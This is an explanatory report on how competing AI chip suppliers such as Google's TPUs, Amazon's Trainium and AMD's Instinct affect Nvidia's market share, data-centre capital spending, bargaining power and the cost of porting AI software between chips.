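# How second-source AI chip supply affects capital spending and the pace of compute growth

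## AI chips, second sources and how compute is counted

An AI accelerator is a chip designed for the arithmetic of training and running AI models. Most of that arithmetic is multiplying large grids of numbers, which an accelerator splits among thousands of small cores that work at the same time. Bank of Italy economists Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* that accelerators do this work several orders of magnitude faster than ordinary processors. The American company Nvidia designs most of the accelerators in use and sells them as GPUs (graphics processing units), a name that dates from when these chips were made for video games. Google, Amazon, AMD, Huawei and a few others design alternatives.

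Accelerators are also the most expensive item in an AI data centre, so a second good supplier may make data centres cheaper and lead companies to build more of them. But chip prices can fall without more chips being made, because nearly all the suppliers use the same factories.

### From design to data centre

Nvidia owns no chip factory. It sends its designs, such as the Blackwell GPU that displaced its older H100 during 2025, to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for other firms. In practice this is TSMC of Taiwan, which the research group Epoch AI estimates has about 90% of the world's capacity for the most advanced chips. TSMC prints the circuits on silicon discs called wafers, and each wafer yields dozens of usable processors.

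An AI processor can calculate far faster than ordinary memory can supply it with data, so it needs high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which is a stack of memory chips placed right beside the processor. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make HBM. A separate step called advanced packaging joins the processor and memory into one unit, and it cannot begin until the memory has arrived. TSMC's version of this step is called CoWoS. According to Epoch AI, the processor is made about 16 weeks before the finished chip ships and packaged about eight weeks before.

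The chips then go to server makers. Dell and Supermicro sell servers under their own names, while Quanta and Foxconn build them for other brands. The most common Blackwell product is a rack that holds 72 GPUs. Most of the racks go to the hyperscalers, the few companies that run the largest cloud data centres, including Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. AI labs such as OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from these companies.

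Google draws up the overall architecture of its chips, and the American chip company Broadcom turns it into a physical design and places the orders with TSMC. Amazon's design unit, Annapurna Labs, gets help from two outside firms, Marvell and Alchip. Google's and Amazon's chips are custom chips, which a large user designs or has designed for itself and may later rent or sell to others. Nvidia and AMD sell merchant chips, which are available to any buyer. TSMC makes both kinds, which then go through packaging lines that, according to Epoch AI, handle virtually all high-end accelerators.

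### Two meanings of "second source"

Strictly, a second source in electronics is a company licensed to make another company's part. Intel, for example, licensed AMD to make its 8086 processor. A computer maker could put either company's chip in the same socket and run the same software, so trouble at one factory did not have to stop production. The arrangement depended on the first company's cooperation. When Intel later would not give AMD what it needed to make the 386, AMD reverse-engineered the chip and the two companies fought over it in court.

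Nobody makes Nvidia's accelerators under licence. In AI, "second source" has come to refer more loosely to any other supplier whose chip can do the same work, even if the customer has to change its software first. Most AI software was developed on Nvidia's programming platform, CUDA, and moving it to another chip takes engineers and time.

The difference goes further than software. The old kind of second source kept the design and added a factory. The AI kind adds a design and, in most cases, keeps the factory. A fire at an Intel plant would have left AMD's 8086 line running, whereas an earthquake that closed TSMC's plants would stop Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD together. (China is the partial exception. Epoch AI notes that Cambricon, a Beijing chip designer, has its accelerators made at the Chinese foundry SMIC.)

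The main alternatives are these:

- Google's TPU (tensor processing unit) trains and runs the company's own Gemini models. Vahdat (2026), in *Introducing TPU 8tx and TPU 8i Max*, counts nearly 100 customers. Google made its first deliveries to customers' own data centres in the second quarter of 2026, but Ghoshal (2026), in *Google is selling TPUs so enterprises can run AI on premises*, reports that it still keeps the bulk for itself or for rent through its cloud.
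- Amazon's Trainium has Anthropic as its largest user. In December 2026 Amazon presented a version for very fast responses, the Trainium3SR, which Xie, Ahmad and Chu (2026), in *The Everything Store Now Sells Annapurna Silicon*, describe as its entry into low-latency computing.
- AMD's Instinct is the main merchant alternative, and the closest thing to a like-for-like rival for a buyer who wants to own the hardware.
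- Microsoft's Maia is a custom chip for Microsoft's own cloud. Little is public about how many there are.
- Meta's MTIA is another custom chip, with Broadcom as partner. Meta had hundreds of thousands in service by March 2026, though Epoch AI thinks most were older versions with a small fraction of an H100's computing power.
- Huawei's Ascend is the leading Chinese-designed accelerator. Until export controls tightened, Huawei got its processors from TSMC and its high-bandwidth memory from abroad.

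Several of these companies are both Nvidia's rivals and its largest customers. *AWS re:Invent CEO Keynote* (Haranas, 2026) reports that Amazon said it would deploy 2 million more Nvidia GPUs over two years, at the same conference where it promoted the next Trainium. A company can use an alternative chip for a long time without replacing its Nvidia purchases.

### What the money buys

Capital spending, or capex, is money spent on assets that last for years. For AI this means chips, servers, buildings and power equipment. Data centres come in sizes measured by electric power, and Epoch AI estimates the full capital cost at $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing equipment. Servers and networking take $26 billion of that. The other $12 billion goes on the building, the land and the utility connections. (Its November 2025 figure was $44 billion, so these numbers do move.)

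Running costs are small by comparison. Epoch AI also models the annual cost of a one-gigawatt site at about $8.5 billion, with the hardware and building spread over their useful lives. Its assumptions about power prices and usage imply an electricity bill of around $0.6 billion a year. The lifespan of the servers matters much more. If the computing equipment wears out or becomes obsolete in three years, the annual cost rises to about $13 billion, and if it lasts seven, the cost falls to about $7 billion. Most of the cost of AI computing is up-front spending on hardware, which is why hardware prices get so much attention.

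AI chips do two kinds of work, training and inference. Training sets a model's internal numbers by running enormous amounts of data through it, and a large training run can occupy tens of thousands of chips for months. Inference is running the finished model each time a user asks it something. It consists of many smaller jobs, so a company can move some of them to an unfamiliar chip without risking a whole model.

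Training compute, the total number of operations used to train a model, is the product of the number of chips, their peak speed, the share of that peak they reach in practice (the utilisation) and the training time. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10¹⁵ eight-bit operations per second, so 100,000 of them training for 100 days at 40% utilisation would perform roughly 7 × 10²⁶ operations. At 30% utilisation, they would perform a quarter fewer. Training compute can therefore grow more slowly than the world's stock of chips if companies use a larger share of the chips for inference or run them at lower utilisation.

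### The H100-equivalent

The usual unit for adding up chips from different designers is the H100-equivalent, named after the most widely used AI chip of 2023 and 2024. Epoch AI divides a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's (1.979 × 10¹⁵), then multiplies by the number of chips. Each of Google's seventh-generation TPUs counts as about 2.3 H100-equivalents, and each of Amazon's Trainium2 chips counts as about two thirds of one. By this measure, the designers that Epoch AI tracks sold over 10 million H100-equivalents in 2025.

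Epoch AI itself calls the unit an imperfect proxy, and it is worth seeing where it goes wrong.

Memory is the clearest example of what a count in H100-equivalents leaves out. Nvidia's H200 has the same processor as the H100, but 76% more memory and 43% more bandwidth, the rate at which data moves between memory and processor. SemiAnalysis' *NVIDIA H100 SXM* and *NVIDIA H200 SXM*, reference pages from a chip research firm, list the same 8-bit speed for both chips, so each counts as one H100-equivalent. But when a model is writing an answer, the processor spends much of its time waiting for data from memory, so the H200 produces materially more text per second.

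Counting compute in H100-equivalents also leaves out networking, so two sets of chips with the same total may differ a lot in how large a model they can comfortably train. Chips in a big training run need to exchange results constantly. The fastest links connect H100s in groups of eight, compared with 72 chips in the common Blackwell rack. Amazon plans to link up to 1,152 chips in this way with Trainium4, due in the second half of 2027, according to 凤凰网's *AWS年终技术演讲炸场！自研AI芯片性能飙10倍，智能体重构云计算底座* (2026), a Chinese report from the company's conference.

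Counting compute by peak speed also ignores differences in software. Patel, Nishball and Knuhtsen (2024), in *MI300X vs H100 vs H200 Benchmark Part 1*, tested AMD's MI300X for five months. On paper, it should have had a large advantage over Nvidia's H100 and H200, but they found that the specifications did not represent what a customer could expect in real training. That result is two years old and doesn't establish how AMD's current chips perform, but it does show the direction of the error. The H100 has the deepest software support of any AI chip, so counting by peak speed will tend to overstate the performance of the alternatives and the compute a second supplier adds.

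Chip counts are also uncertain, and again more so for the alternatives to Nvidia. Nvidia publishes a good deal about its sales, while Amazon publishes much less. Epoch AI first estimated that there were 2.5 million Trainium2 chips, but Amazon later disclosed a figure of 1.4 million. The estimates also count delivered chips, some of which will not yet be installed in a building with power.

### How a second supplier could add compute

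With a common unit, the arithmetic of growth is short:

compute added in a year = spending ÷ full cost per unit of compute, unless a scarce input sets a lower limit

"Full cost" includes the chip, server, network and building. Suppose one gigawatt holds a million H100-equivalents. Each then costs $38,000, of which $26,000 is servers and networking. An industry that spends $380 billion adds 10 million units, if the factories can make that many.

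The most obvious way for a second supplier to change the result is by lowering prices. If competition cut the price of servers and networking by 10%, the full cost per unit would fall by just under 7%, to $35,400, because the building would cost the same. The same $380 billion would then buy about 10.7 million units. A 10% cut to the chip price alone would have a smaller effect, since the chip is only part of the server. Larger effects are possible in theory. *How much does a GW of data center capacity actually cost* reports an estimate by the investment analyst Stacy Rasgon that the same capital would fund nearly 19% more racks if the chip supplier's gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of making the product) were around 50%, as for custom chips. The estimate doesn't account for how much useful work each rack does, and it assumes that the additional racks can be built.

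Total spending need not stay at $380 billion, though. A company with a fixed budget will use the saving to buy more compute, while one that needs a fixed amount of compute will reduce its capital spending. A third company may find projects worth doing at $35,400 that weren't at $38,000, and its spending will rise if those projects cost more than the price cut saves. Whether competition among chip suppliers raises or lowers investment depends on which of these cases describes the hyperscalers, and that is an empirical question.

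Delivery times can matter even when prices do not change. Among the sites Epoch AI had tracked by late 2025, the time from the start of construction to one gigawatt ranged from one year to 3.6 years, so a buyer commits to the building long before the chips exist. If the chips come late, the building stands idle. At the rate Epoch AI uses to spread building costs over time, each idle month costs about $130 million for a $12 billion building. A second supplier that can fill the gap brings compute online sooner, and a buyer who can count on one may be willing to start construction earlier.

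All of this assumes that factories can meet demand. If there were only enough high-bandwidth memory for 8 million units in the earlier example, the industry would get 8 million at either price, even though $380 billion could pay for 10 million at the old price and 10.7 million at the new one. The price cut would change who keeps the money, and perhaps who gets the chips. Such a shortage is plausible. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and high-bandwidth memory in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced processor wafers.

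A new supplier can still raise the limit on total computing supply by using inputs that the others do not, such as a different foundry or packaging line, or by getting more computing out of each unit of the scarce input. Gains of the second kind are hard to judge from a count of H100-equivalents. An H100 carries five stacks of memory and an H200 carries six stacks of a more advanced type, as the think tank IFP points out. A factory that switches from H200s to H100s therefore gets more H100-equivalents out of the same memory, but the chips are worse at inference. If a rival's chip needs about as much of the same memory and packaging as Nvidia's, each one that TSMC packages takes the place of an Nvidia chip.

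## How concentrated the AI chip market is

Estimates of Nvidia's share of the AI chip market run from about 65% to about 90%, and they could all be roughly right because they measure different things. *Nvidia’s Trillion-Dollar Chip Market Has Friends and Foes Closing In*, an August 2026 Bloomberg article on Advisor Perspectives, gives Nvidia roughly 90% of accelerators. *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the AI supply chain (Akimitsu, 2026), puts its share at 86% as of July. Tom's Hardware's *The custom AI ASIC state of play (May 2026)* puts it at about 70%. In Epoch AI's sales data, Nvidia chips make up about 65% of the computing capacity sold from 2022 to late 2025.

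### Where the gap comes from

Epoch AI estimates each designer's quarterly sales in number of chips, H100-equivalents and dollars. The table shows Nvidia's share by each measure for the third quarter of 2025, the last complete quarter in the January 2026 edition of the data.

| Share of third-quarter 2025 sales | Nvidia | Google | Amazon | AMD | Huawei |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 38% | 29% | 21% | 4% | 7% |
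| Computing capacity | 61% | 20% | 10% | 5% | 3% |
| Purchase cost | 77% | 7% | 4% | 4% | 7% |
| Computing capacity, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 88% | – | – | 7% | 5% |
| Purchase cost, without Google's and Amazon's chips | 87% | – | – | 5% | 8% |

Chip count is the least useful measure of concentration, because an Nvidia B300 has almost four times the computing capacity of an Amazon Trainium2.

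Nvidia's share is 16 points higher when measured by cost instead of capacity, while Google's is almost two thirds lower. Epoch AI puts the average B300 at $43,000 and Google's seventh-generation TPU at about $11,700, or roughly $17,000 and $5,000 per H100-equivalent. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* values an Nvidia chip at what the customer pays, which includes Nvidia's profit. But it values a TPU at what Google pays suppliers such as Broadcom, which leaves out the salaries of Google's own chip designers. Part of Google's small share by cost comes from this difference in valuation.

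The last two rows leave out the chips that Google and Amazon had made for their own data centres. Nvidia's share is then 87% or 88%, with little difference between counting dollars and counting computing capacity. Whether these chips are included is therefore enough to explain most of the gap between 65% and 86%. Akimitsu attributes the 86% to unnamed analysts, so it's hard to be sure which chips they counted, but the figure is close to Nvidia's share of merchant chips alone. Leaving out Huawei as well raises Nvidia's share to 92% of capacity and 95% of cost, so Bloomberg's 90% falls between the shares with and without Huawei. The 70% from Tom's Hardware seems to include custom chips. The same article cites a forecast that servers with custom chips will make up 27.8% of AI server shipments in 2026, which would leave 72% for Nvidia and the other merchant suppliers.

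Capacity is the right measure of how much of the world's compute comes from alternatives. The merchant figure was more accurate for a start-up that wanted to buy accelerators in 2025, because Google would rent it a TPU but would not sell it one. Google's own-use chips still affected that start-up, because each TPU that Google installed reduced its need for Nvidia chips and left more for other buyers, as long as the two chips weren't competing for the same packaging.

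The distinction between merchant and custom chips also became less clear in 2026. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that in one week of October, OpenAI said it planned to buy TPUs, Oracle became the first major cloud outside Google to offer them, and Anthropic disclosed about $400 billion of computing commitments tied to them. Leaving TPUs out of market share figures therefore made less sense at the end of 2026 than a year earlier.

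It is less clear that Nvidia's share has fallen. Josh You of Epoch AI estimates in *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* that Broadcom shipped about 800,000 TPUs in the third quarter of 2026, with a total capacity of 2 million H100-equivalents. That was twice the capacity shipped in the previous quarter and about 2.5 times Epoch AI's figure for a year earlier. But analysts expected Nvidia's revenue for the quarter to July to nearly double from a year earlier, to $92 billion, and its newer chips deliver more computing per dollar than its old ones. Google may therefore have done little more than keep pace with Nvidia.

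Revenue gives a rough check. 24/7 Wall St.'s *Broadcom Q3 2026* (2026) reports $16.7 billion of AI chip revenue at Broadcom for about the same quarter. AMD's data-centre division took in $6.7 billion, and Amazon says its chip business would earn over $25 billion a year if it stood alone, or about $6 billion a quarter. Set against Nvidia's $92 billion, these figures suggest that Nvidia still had about three quarters of the four companies' combined revenue. They can't show a trend because the categories match badly. AMD's figure includes ordinary server processors, and Nvidia's includes gaming.

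### The concentration index

Economists usually summarise market shares with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of every firm's percentage share. A market with one seller scores 100², or 10,000, and a market with four equal sellers scores 2,500. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score.

For computing capacity in the third quarter of 2025, the sum is:

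61.0² + 20.5² + 10.0² + 5.2² + 3.4² ≈ 4,280

A market with about 2.3 equal-sized firms would have the same index value. Most of the index comes from Nvidia, whose squared share contributes about 3,720 points.

The January data still include Epoch AI's overestimate of Trainium2 numbers. If the error was spread evenly over time, correcting it lowers Amazon's share for the quarter from 10% to about 6%, raises Nvidia's to 64% and raises the index to about 4,600. The data also leave out Microsoft's and Meta's custom chips. Including them would lower the other companies' shares and the index, but the effect should be small because both companies produce far fewer chips than Google or Amazon, according to Epoch AI.

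The index is about 6,100 by purchase cost, or about 7,700 without Google's and Amazon's chips. Since 2023, US competition agencies have treated markets above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Every version here is well above that threshold, even the one based on the number of chips, which gives Nvidia's rivals their largest share and comes to about 2,800. For comparison, Akimitsu calculates 1,410 for cloud computing and 8,100 for advanced packaging.

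A high index doesn't prove that a company can charge what it likes. Akimitsu cites the economist Carl Shapiro's warning that concentration is an unreliable measure of market power, since a firm may have won its share by making a better product. The index also doesn't account for buyers, which are unusually large in the AI chip market.

### A few large buyers

The five big American hyperscalers owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, up from 63% in early 2024. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts Google first with about 5 million H100-equivalents, roughly a quarter of the world total. TPUs, Google's own chips, provide almost 4 million of those (the estimate ranges from 3.1 to 4.5 million), or more than three quarters of its capacity. Microsoft had just under 3.5 million H100-equivalents, Amazon about 2.5 million, Meta 2.25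 million and Oracle just over 1 million, according to a repost of Epoch AI's figures on longform.social. All Chinese companies together had about 5% of the world total.

Nvidia depends on the same five companies less than these numbers suggest. In the quarter that ended in January 2026, they provided slightly over half of its data-centre revenue, and revenue from its other customers was growing faster. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 Microsoft provided 21% of that revenue, Meta about 13%, Amazon and Google about 9% each, and Oracle 7% or 8%. Squaring these shares and adding them gives a concentration index of about 830, and the many smaller customers would add little to it. Nvidia's buyers are therefore much less concentrated than the sellers they can choose from.

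TPUs and Trainium account for most of the difference between owning 71% of compute and providing half of Nvidia's revenue. For example, the research firm Omdia estimated that in 2024 Microsoft bought 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, while Google bought 169,000. Google nevertheless had more compute than Microsoft by the end of 2025.

### Bargaining with one large seller

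Microsoft accounts for a fifth of Nvidia's data-centre business, so Nvidia has a reason to negotiate with it. A seller with many small buyers can set a price and let each buyer take it or leave it, because it loses almost nothing if one of them walks away. The terms Nvidia and Microsoft agree on depend on what each company would do without a deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that an Nvidia GPU costs $10,000 to make and would earn its buyer $60,000 over its life, after running costs. A buyer with no alternative would gain by buying at any price below $60,000. A buyer that could net $20,000 by using its own chip for the same work should refuse to pay more than $40,000. This limit holds even if the buyer never installs its own chips, as long as Nvidia believes it could.

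Nvidia also has a lowest price it will accept, which depends on supply. Large buyers therefore have much less bargaining power in a shortage. If Nvidia has GPUs to spare, it gains from any sale above $10,000, so a large buyer has a lot of room to push the price down. If Nvidia has sold out and the next customer in the queue is offering $38,000, it has no reason to accept less, and the large buyer can negotiate only over the $2,000 between $38,000 and $40,000.

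The available data on actual prices fit this fairly well. Hyperscalers pay less than the average customer, but the discount seems modest. Epoch AI cites SemiAnalysis estimates of $3.2 million to $3.5 million for a rack of 72 Blackwell GPUs, with the price varying between hyperscalers and smaller clouds. In August 2026, with chips scarce, Bloomberg reported that Nvidia had told some of its biggest customers to expect server prices to rise, by more than 15% in many cases.

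Cloud companies also have less bargaining power with Nvidia than their size implies because they buy many of their chips to rent out. Customers whose software runs on CUDA want Nvidia chips, and if Amazon doesn't have them, those customers can go to Microsoft or Oracle. For this reason, Epoch AI thinks Amazon and Google are unlikely to cut back sharply on Nvidia chips. About a quarter of Amazon's capital spending still goes to Nvidia, according to Advisor Perspectives.

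### Who has no chip of their own

Among Nvidia's large customers, only Google and Amazon have installed their own chips on a scale comparable to their Nvidia purchases. But an industry analyst cited by Epoch AI claims that a shortage of its TPUs has forced Google to buy Nvidia GPUs in large quantities. Microsoft and Meta have their own chips but still rely mainly on Nvidia. Meta's spending on Nvidia rose during 2026, even as it signed agreements with many other chip companies.

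Oracle and smaller clouds such as CoreWeave have no accelerators of their own. OpenAI is in a similar position for now. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* describes OpenAI as using predominantly Nvidia chips, mostly rented on long contracts, so it can't change its mix quickly. OpenAI and Broadcom have developed a chip called Jalapeno, due in data centres in late 2026, but it will only run inference at first, and OpenAI's training will stay on Nvidia chips.

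A company can have alternatives to Nvidia without making its own chips. Anthropic, for example, gets most of its compute from Google and Amazon, and has contracts to use TPUs, Trainium and AMD's chips. In October, OpenAI and Oracle turned to Google's TPUs too. But Google competes with OpenAI and Anthropic in AI models, and with Oracle in cloud computing. Using TPUs would make these companies less dependent on Nvidia but more dependent on a rival that already owns a quarter of the world's AI compute.

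### Competition inquiries

A competition authority normally has to define a market before it can say that a company dominates it, and Nvidia's share of the AI chip market depends heavily on the definition. When the European Commission cleared Nvidia's purchase of the software company Run:ai in December 2024, it considered the market for data-centre GPUs and found that Nvidia was probably dominant. This definition excludes TPUs and Trainium, the two largest alternatives to Nvidia's chips, because they aren't GPUs, so it puts Nvidia's share closer to 90% than to 60%.

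China's market regulator went further, opening an investigation in December 2024 and announcing a preliminary finding in September 2025 that Nvidia had violated the country's anti-monopoly law. When China approved Nvidia's purchase of Mellanox, a maker of networking equipment, in 2020, it required Nvidia to keep supplying GPU accelerators and networking equipment to Chinese customers on fair terms. The case is about whether Nvidia met the conditions of that approval, and has little to do with its share of world compute.

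France's competition authority has collected information from Nvidia for an inquiry into graphics cards and cloud computing that began in 2023. The press reported in 2024 that the US Justice Department was investigating whether Nvidia made it harder for customers to switch suppliers, though Nvidia said at the time that it had received no subpoena.

Official studies of AI competition have mostly looked at parts of the industry other than the accelerator market. Akimitsu notes that Britain's 2023 review covered foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as chatbots, and treated compute only as a barrier to entering that market. The US Federal Trade Commission's 2025 study examined partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including their effect on access to computing power. If an authority does study the accelerator market, Google's sales of TPUs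 to outside customers will strengthen Nvidia's case for defining that market more widely. Under the wider definition, Nvidia's share of capacity in late 2025 was closer to 60% than 90%.

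## What makes an alternative chip supplier credible

An accelerator is a credible alternative to Nvidia's only if the buyer could use it in volume. Only such chips put competitive pressure on Nvidia. The chip has to run the buyer's models fast and cheaply enough, connect in large numbers, work with the buyer's software and arrive when promised. Its designer also has to seem likely to keep making better ones. Few chips meet all these requirements, and one that suits Anthropic may be useless to a hospital group.

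### Speed on the buyer's own work

Peak speeds on a data sheet are a poor guide to real work, as SemiAnalysis found when it tested AMD's MI300X in 2024, so a serious buyer rents some chips and tries its own models on them. The nearest public substitute is InferenceX, an open-source benchmark that SemiAnalysis runs continuously on hundreds of chips, using popular free software for serving models (Patel, Quilici and Shan, *InferenceX v2*, 2026). It reports cost and speed together because an operator can trade one for the other. Serving hundreds of users at once instead of a few makes text cheaper to produce but slower for each user.

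AMD's MI355X, which competes with Nvidia's B200, struggles to generate text at high speeds for each user. SemiAnalysis' *Inference Cost per Million Tokens* compares the chips running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open Chinese model with 1.6 trillion parameters (the internal numbers set during training). With prompts of about 8,000 tokens, which are words or parts of words, the B200 reached the target of 200 tokens per second for each user and the MI355X could not. In a harder test that imitates an AI agent doing a long task, none of the Nvidia systems with a result reached that speed either. The speed limit would matter to a company that sells a fast coding assistant, but not to one that processes documents overnight.

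These results go out of date within weeks. SemiAnalysis' *Agentic inference costs* shows that, on a smaller DeepSeek model, the MI355X's cost fell 40% from its 12 October 2026 result, and that of Nvidia's B300 fell 56% from its 2 October result. New software can matter more than new hardware. SemiAnalysis' *InferenceX Articles* describes TileRT, an engine that merges all the steps of producing a token into one program that runs continuously. With TileRT, a single B200 server reached up to 500 tokens per second per user, about three times the speed of a newer 72-GPU rack with conventional software.

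### Cost per unit of useful work

A slower chip can still be the better purchase if it is cheap enough. In July 2026 the average rental price was $4.71 an hour for an MI355X and $7.80 for a B200, according to Signal65's *AMD Instinct MI355X vs NVIDIA HGX B200* (2026). The MI355X produced 30% more text than the B200 on one mid-sized model, 27% more on another and 14% less on the larger Kimi-K2.6. It produced more text per dollar on all three, from 42% more on Kimi-K2.6 to 115% more on the first model.

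SemiAnalysis' *Agentic Inference Costs* found the opposite. The MI355X cost 138% more than the B200 for the same work when the chips ran DeepSeek V4 Pro as an agent at 50 tokens per second. The results differ partly because Signal65 used on-demand rental rates, which include the cloud company's profit and any premium for Nvidia chips during a shortage, whereas SemiAnalysis estimated what a hyperscaler pays to own and run the hardware. The workloads were also very different, and Signal65 tested the MI355X at TensorWave, a cloud that specialises in AMD. SemiAnalysis' figure is the better guide for a lab that serves very large models to agents, while Signal65's is closer to what a company would see if it rented a few servers for a mid-sized open model.

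Benchmark settings can also decide which chip wins. AMD objects in *The Many Aspects of Inference Performance* that Nvidia's published comparison used 4-bit arithmetic and multi-token prediction, in which a model drafts several tokens ahead and checks them in one pass. With 8-bit arithmetic and no drafting, AMD finds its chip cheaper than Nvidia's GB300 when serving many users. But jianyuh (2026) reports in *The State of Scaling LLM Inference (NV vs. AMD)* that drafting cut the GB300's cost from about $2.35 to $0.11 per million tokens, so customers who would use drafting learn little from a test without it.

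For TPUs, the gap between the seller's figures and outside ones is even wider. Tom's Hardware reports Google's claim that its sixth-generation TPU does about four times as much work per dollar as a rented H100. But according to the news site Aigazine, the testing firm Artificial Analysis ran Meta's Llama 3.3 70B on both chips and measured a cost of $5.13 per million tokens on the TPU and $1.06 on the H100. One likely reason is that outside engineers had put far more work into running Llama on Nvidia chips. Google also puts the total cost of its seventh-generation chip, Ironwood, at about 44% below that of Nvidia's GB200, but that is the cost to Google, and outside customers also have to pay Google's margin.

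### Networking

Many of the largest models use a design called mixture of experts, which splits much of the model into separate blocks, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. DeepSeek R1, for example, has 256 experts in a layer. Spreading them over eight GPUs puts 32 on each chip, while spreading them over 64 GPUs puts only four on each. As jianyuh explains, the wider arrangement sends more tokens to each expert, so a chip does more arithmetic each time it fetches that expert's parameters from memory. But the chips must constantly exchange data, so the wider arrangement is worthwhile only if the links between them are fast.

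AMD's MI355X comes in servers of eight, which puts it at a disadvantage against systems that link more chips. Helios, AMD's full-rack system, began reaching customers in the third quarter of 2026. Google and Amazon had larger linked systems earlier. Tom's Hardware lists up to 9,216 of Google's Ironwood chips in one linked group and 144 chips in Amazon's largest Trainium3 system. But linking more chips doesn't always make the work cheaper. In SemiAnalysis' agent test, Nvidia's 72-GPU GB300 rack cost 54% more than the B200 for the same work.

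Training is a harder test of the network because thousands of chips must wait for the slowest one at every step. A short benchmark cannot prove that a system can sustain training for months.

### What CUDA is and what has to change

CUDA is the set of tools that Nvidia has built since the mid-2000s for programming its GPUs. It includes an extension of the C++ language, a compiler, and libraries of ready-made routines for jobs such as multiplying matrices or moving data between GPUs. A kernel is a routine that runs on the GPU. To make a kernel fast, a programmer cuts the data into tiles that fit the chip's small on-board memory, decides how many threads will work on each tile, and chooses when to fetch the next tile. Choices that suit one chip may not suit another. Nvidia's GPUs run threads in groups of 32 and AMD's Instinct chips in groups of 64, so a kernel that assumes 32 may waste half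 of an AMD processor or give wrong answers.

Most AI researchers never write a kernel. They describe their models in PyTorch, a Python library that Meta created, or in JAX, a similar one from Google. The same line of PyTorch calls Nvidia's matrix routine on an Nvidia GPU and AMD's on an AMD one, so the description of the model moves almost unchanged. The work is in everything around it. To move a large training job, engineers have to:

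- replace any hand-written CUDA kernels, often the ones for attention (the step that relates each token to earlier ones) and for sending tokens to experts
- divide the model among the chips again, since the new ones have different amounts of memory and different links
- check that the new chip's rounding and low-precision number formats don't spoil the training
- rebuild the systems that save progress, detect broken chips and restart the job

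Several tools reduce the work of moving code from Nvidia's chips to another supplier's. ROCm, AMD's counterpart to CUDA, includes a near copy of CUDA's C++ functions and a program that translates existing code. The translator works well on plain code but not on kernels that use Nvidia's own low-level instructions, which are often the fastest. Triton, a language from OpenAI, lets a programmer describe the work on one tile, or block of data, and leaves the arrangement of threads to a compiler that can target both Nvidia and AMD. The programmer usually still has to find new tile sizes. XLA, the compiler beneath JAX, takes a whole program, merges steps where it can and generates code for a TPU or a GPU, so a team that already uses JAX can move to TPUs with much less rewriting. PyTorch programs can also use XLA, but it works best when the size of every array is known in advance, and PyTorch users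 often let sizes change during a run.

Running a finished model, called inference, is much easier to move to another supplier's chips than training one. Inference needs only the forward calculation, and free serving programs such as vLLM and SGLang already work on both Nvidia and AMD chips. Engineers can send the same prompts to both systems, compare the answers the same day and switch back if something goes wrong. Training adds a backward calculation and an update to every parameter, and a small numerical fault may take weeks to show. According to Tom's Hardware, Meta runs inference on its own MTIA chips and trains its most advanced models on Nvidia's.

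Making AI software work on different suppliers' chips is still hard enough that rich companies spend heavily on it. Anthropic has built software that assigns each job to a suitable chip from Amazon, Google, Nvidia or AMD. This took "years of significant investment", according to its share prospectus, quoted in Forlini's *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute* (2026). Parekh notes that OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the tuning of its top models for training and inference on TPUs. Amazon bought the start-up Decart AI for $7.5 billion, and AiSeek's *Amazon plans to sell its in-house AI chips* (2026) relays reports that the purchase could help with software compatibility.

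### When switching pays

The cost of porting software is mostly fixed, while the saving grows with every chip. Switching therefore pays when

saving per chip × number of chips > porting cost

At Signal65's rental prices, an hour on an MI355X cost $4.71. The chip did 86% of the work of a B200 on Kimi-K2.6, so that hour replaced $6.71 worth of B200 time. The saving is roughly $2.00 an hour, or about $17,500 a year for a chip that runs all the time. The table repeats the calculation for other levels of performance.

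| Work done by an MI355X, compared with a B200 | Saving per chip per year | 10,000 chips | 1,000,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 130% | $47,600 | $476 million | $47.6 billion |
| 86% | $17,500 | $175 million | $17.5 billion |
| 60% | about zero | about zero | about zero |
| 50% | –$7,100 | –$71 million | –$7.1 billion |

Companies rarely publish their porting costs, so the figures in this example are invented. Paying 100 engineers $1 million each for a year and buying 1,000 AMD chips for them to test on would cost about $140 million. At the 86% level, a buyer would break even at 8,000 chips. A buyer of 10,000 chips would recover the cost in about ten months, and a buyer of a million would recover it in three days.

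The smaller buyer's case is fragile. Large customers negotiate discounts, and if these halved the saving per chip, the 10,000-chip buyer would need 19 months to recover the cost of porting, by which time a new generation of chips might need fresh tuning. If porting instead cost ten times as much, recovering the cost would take eight years, longer than the chips are likely to be worth running. The million-chip buyer would recover even that higher cost in a month.

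Delays hurt both buyers in proportion. An MI355X that sits idle for six months while engineers fix its software costs more than $20,000 in rent, more than a year's saving at the 86% level. If the chip does less than 60% of a B200's work, buying more of them increases the loss.

Very few companies operate at the larger scale. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that Anthropic used 1.19 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025 and OpenAI 1.74 million, with wide margins of error. By then, Anthropic had agreed to take up to a million TPUs. For most other firms, the practical options are to rent alternative chips with the software already working or to move only inference to them. AI coding tools could also lower the threshold by helping to write kernels, which are short pieces of code that engineers can check against a known answer.

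### Volumes promised and delivered

TPUs and Trainium can handle the most demanding AI work, including training leading models. Google trains Gemini on TPUs, and Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Trainium, TPUs and Nvidia GPUs. *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (Downing, 2026) reports that less than a third of Anthropic's $8.9 billion compute bill for the first half of 2026 went on serving customers. Google and Amazon supply most of Anthropic's compute, so their chips probably do much of its research and training as well as its inference.

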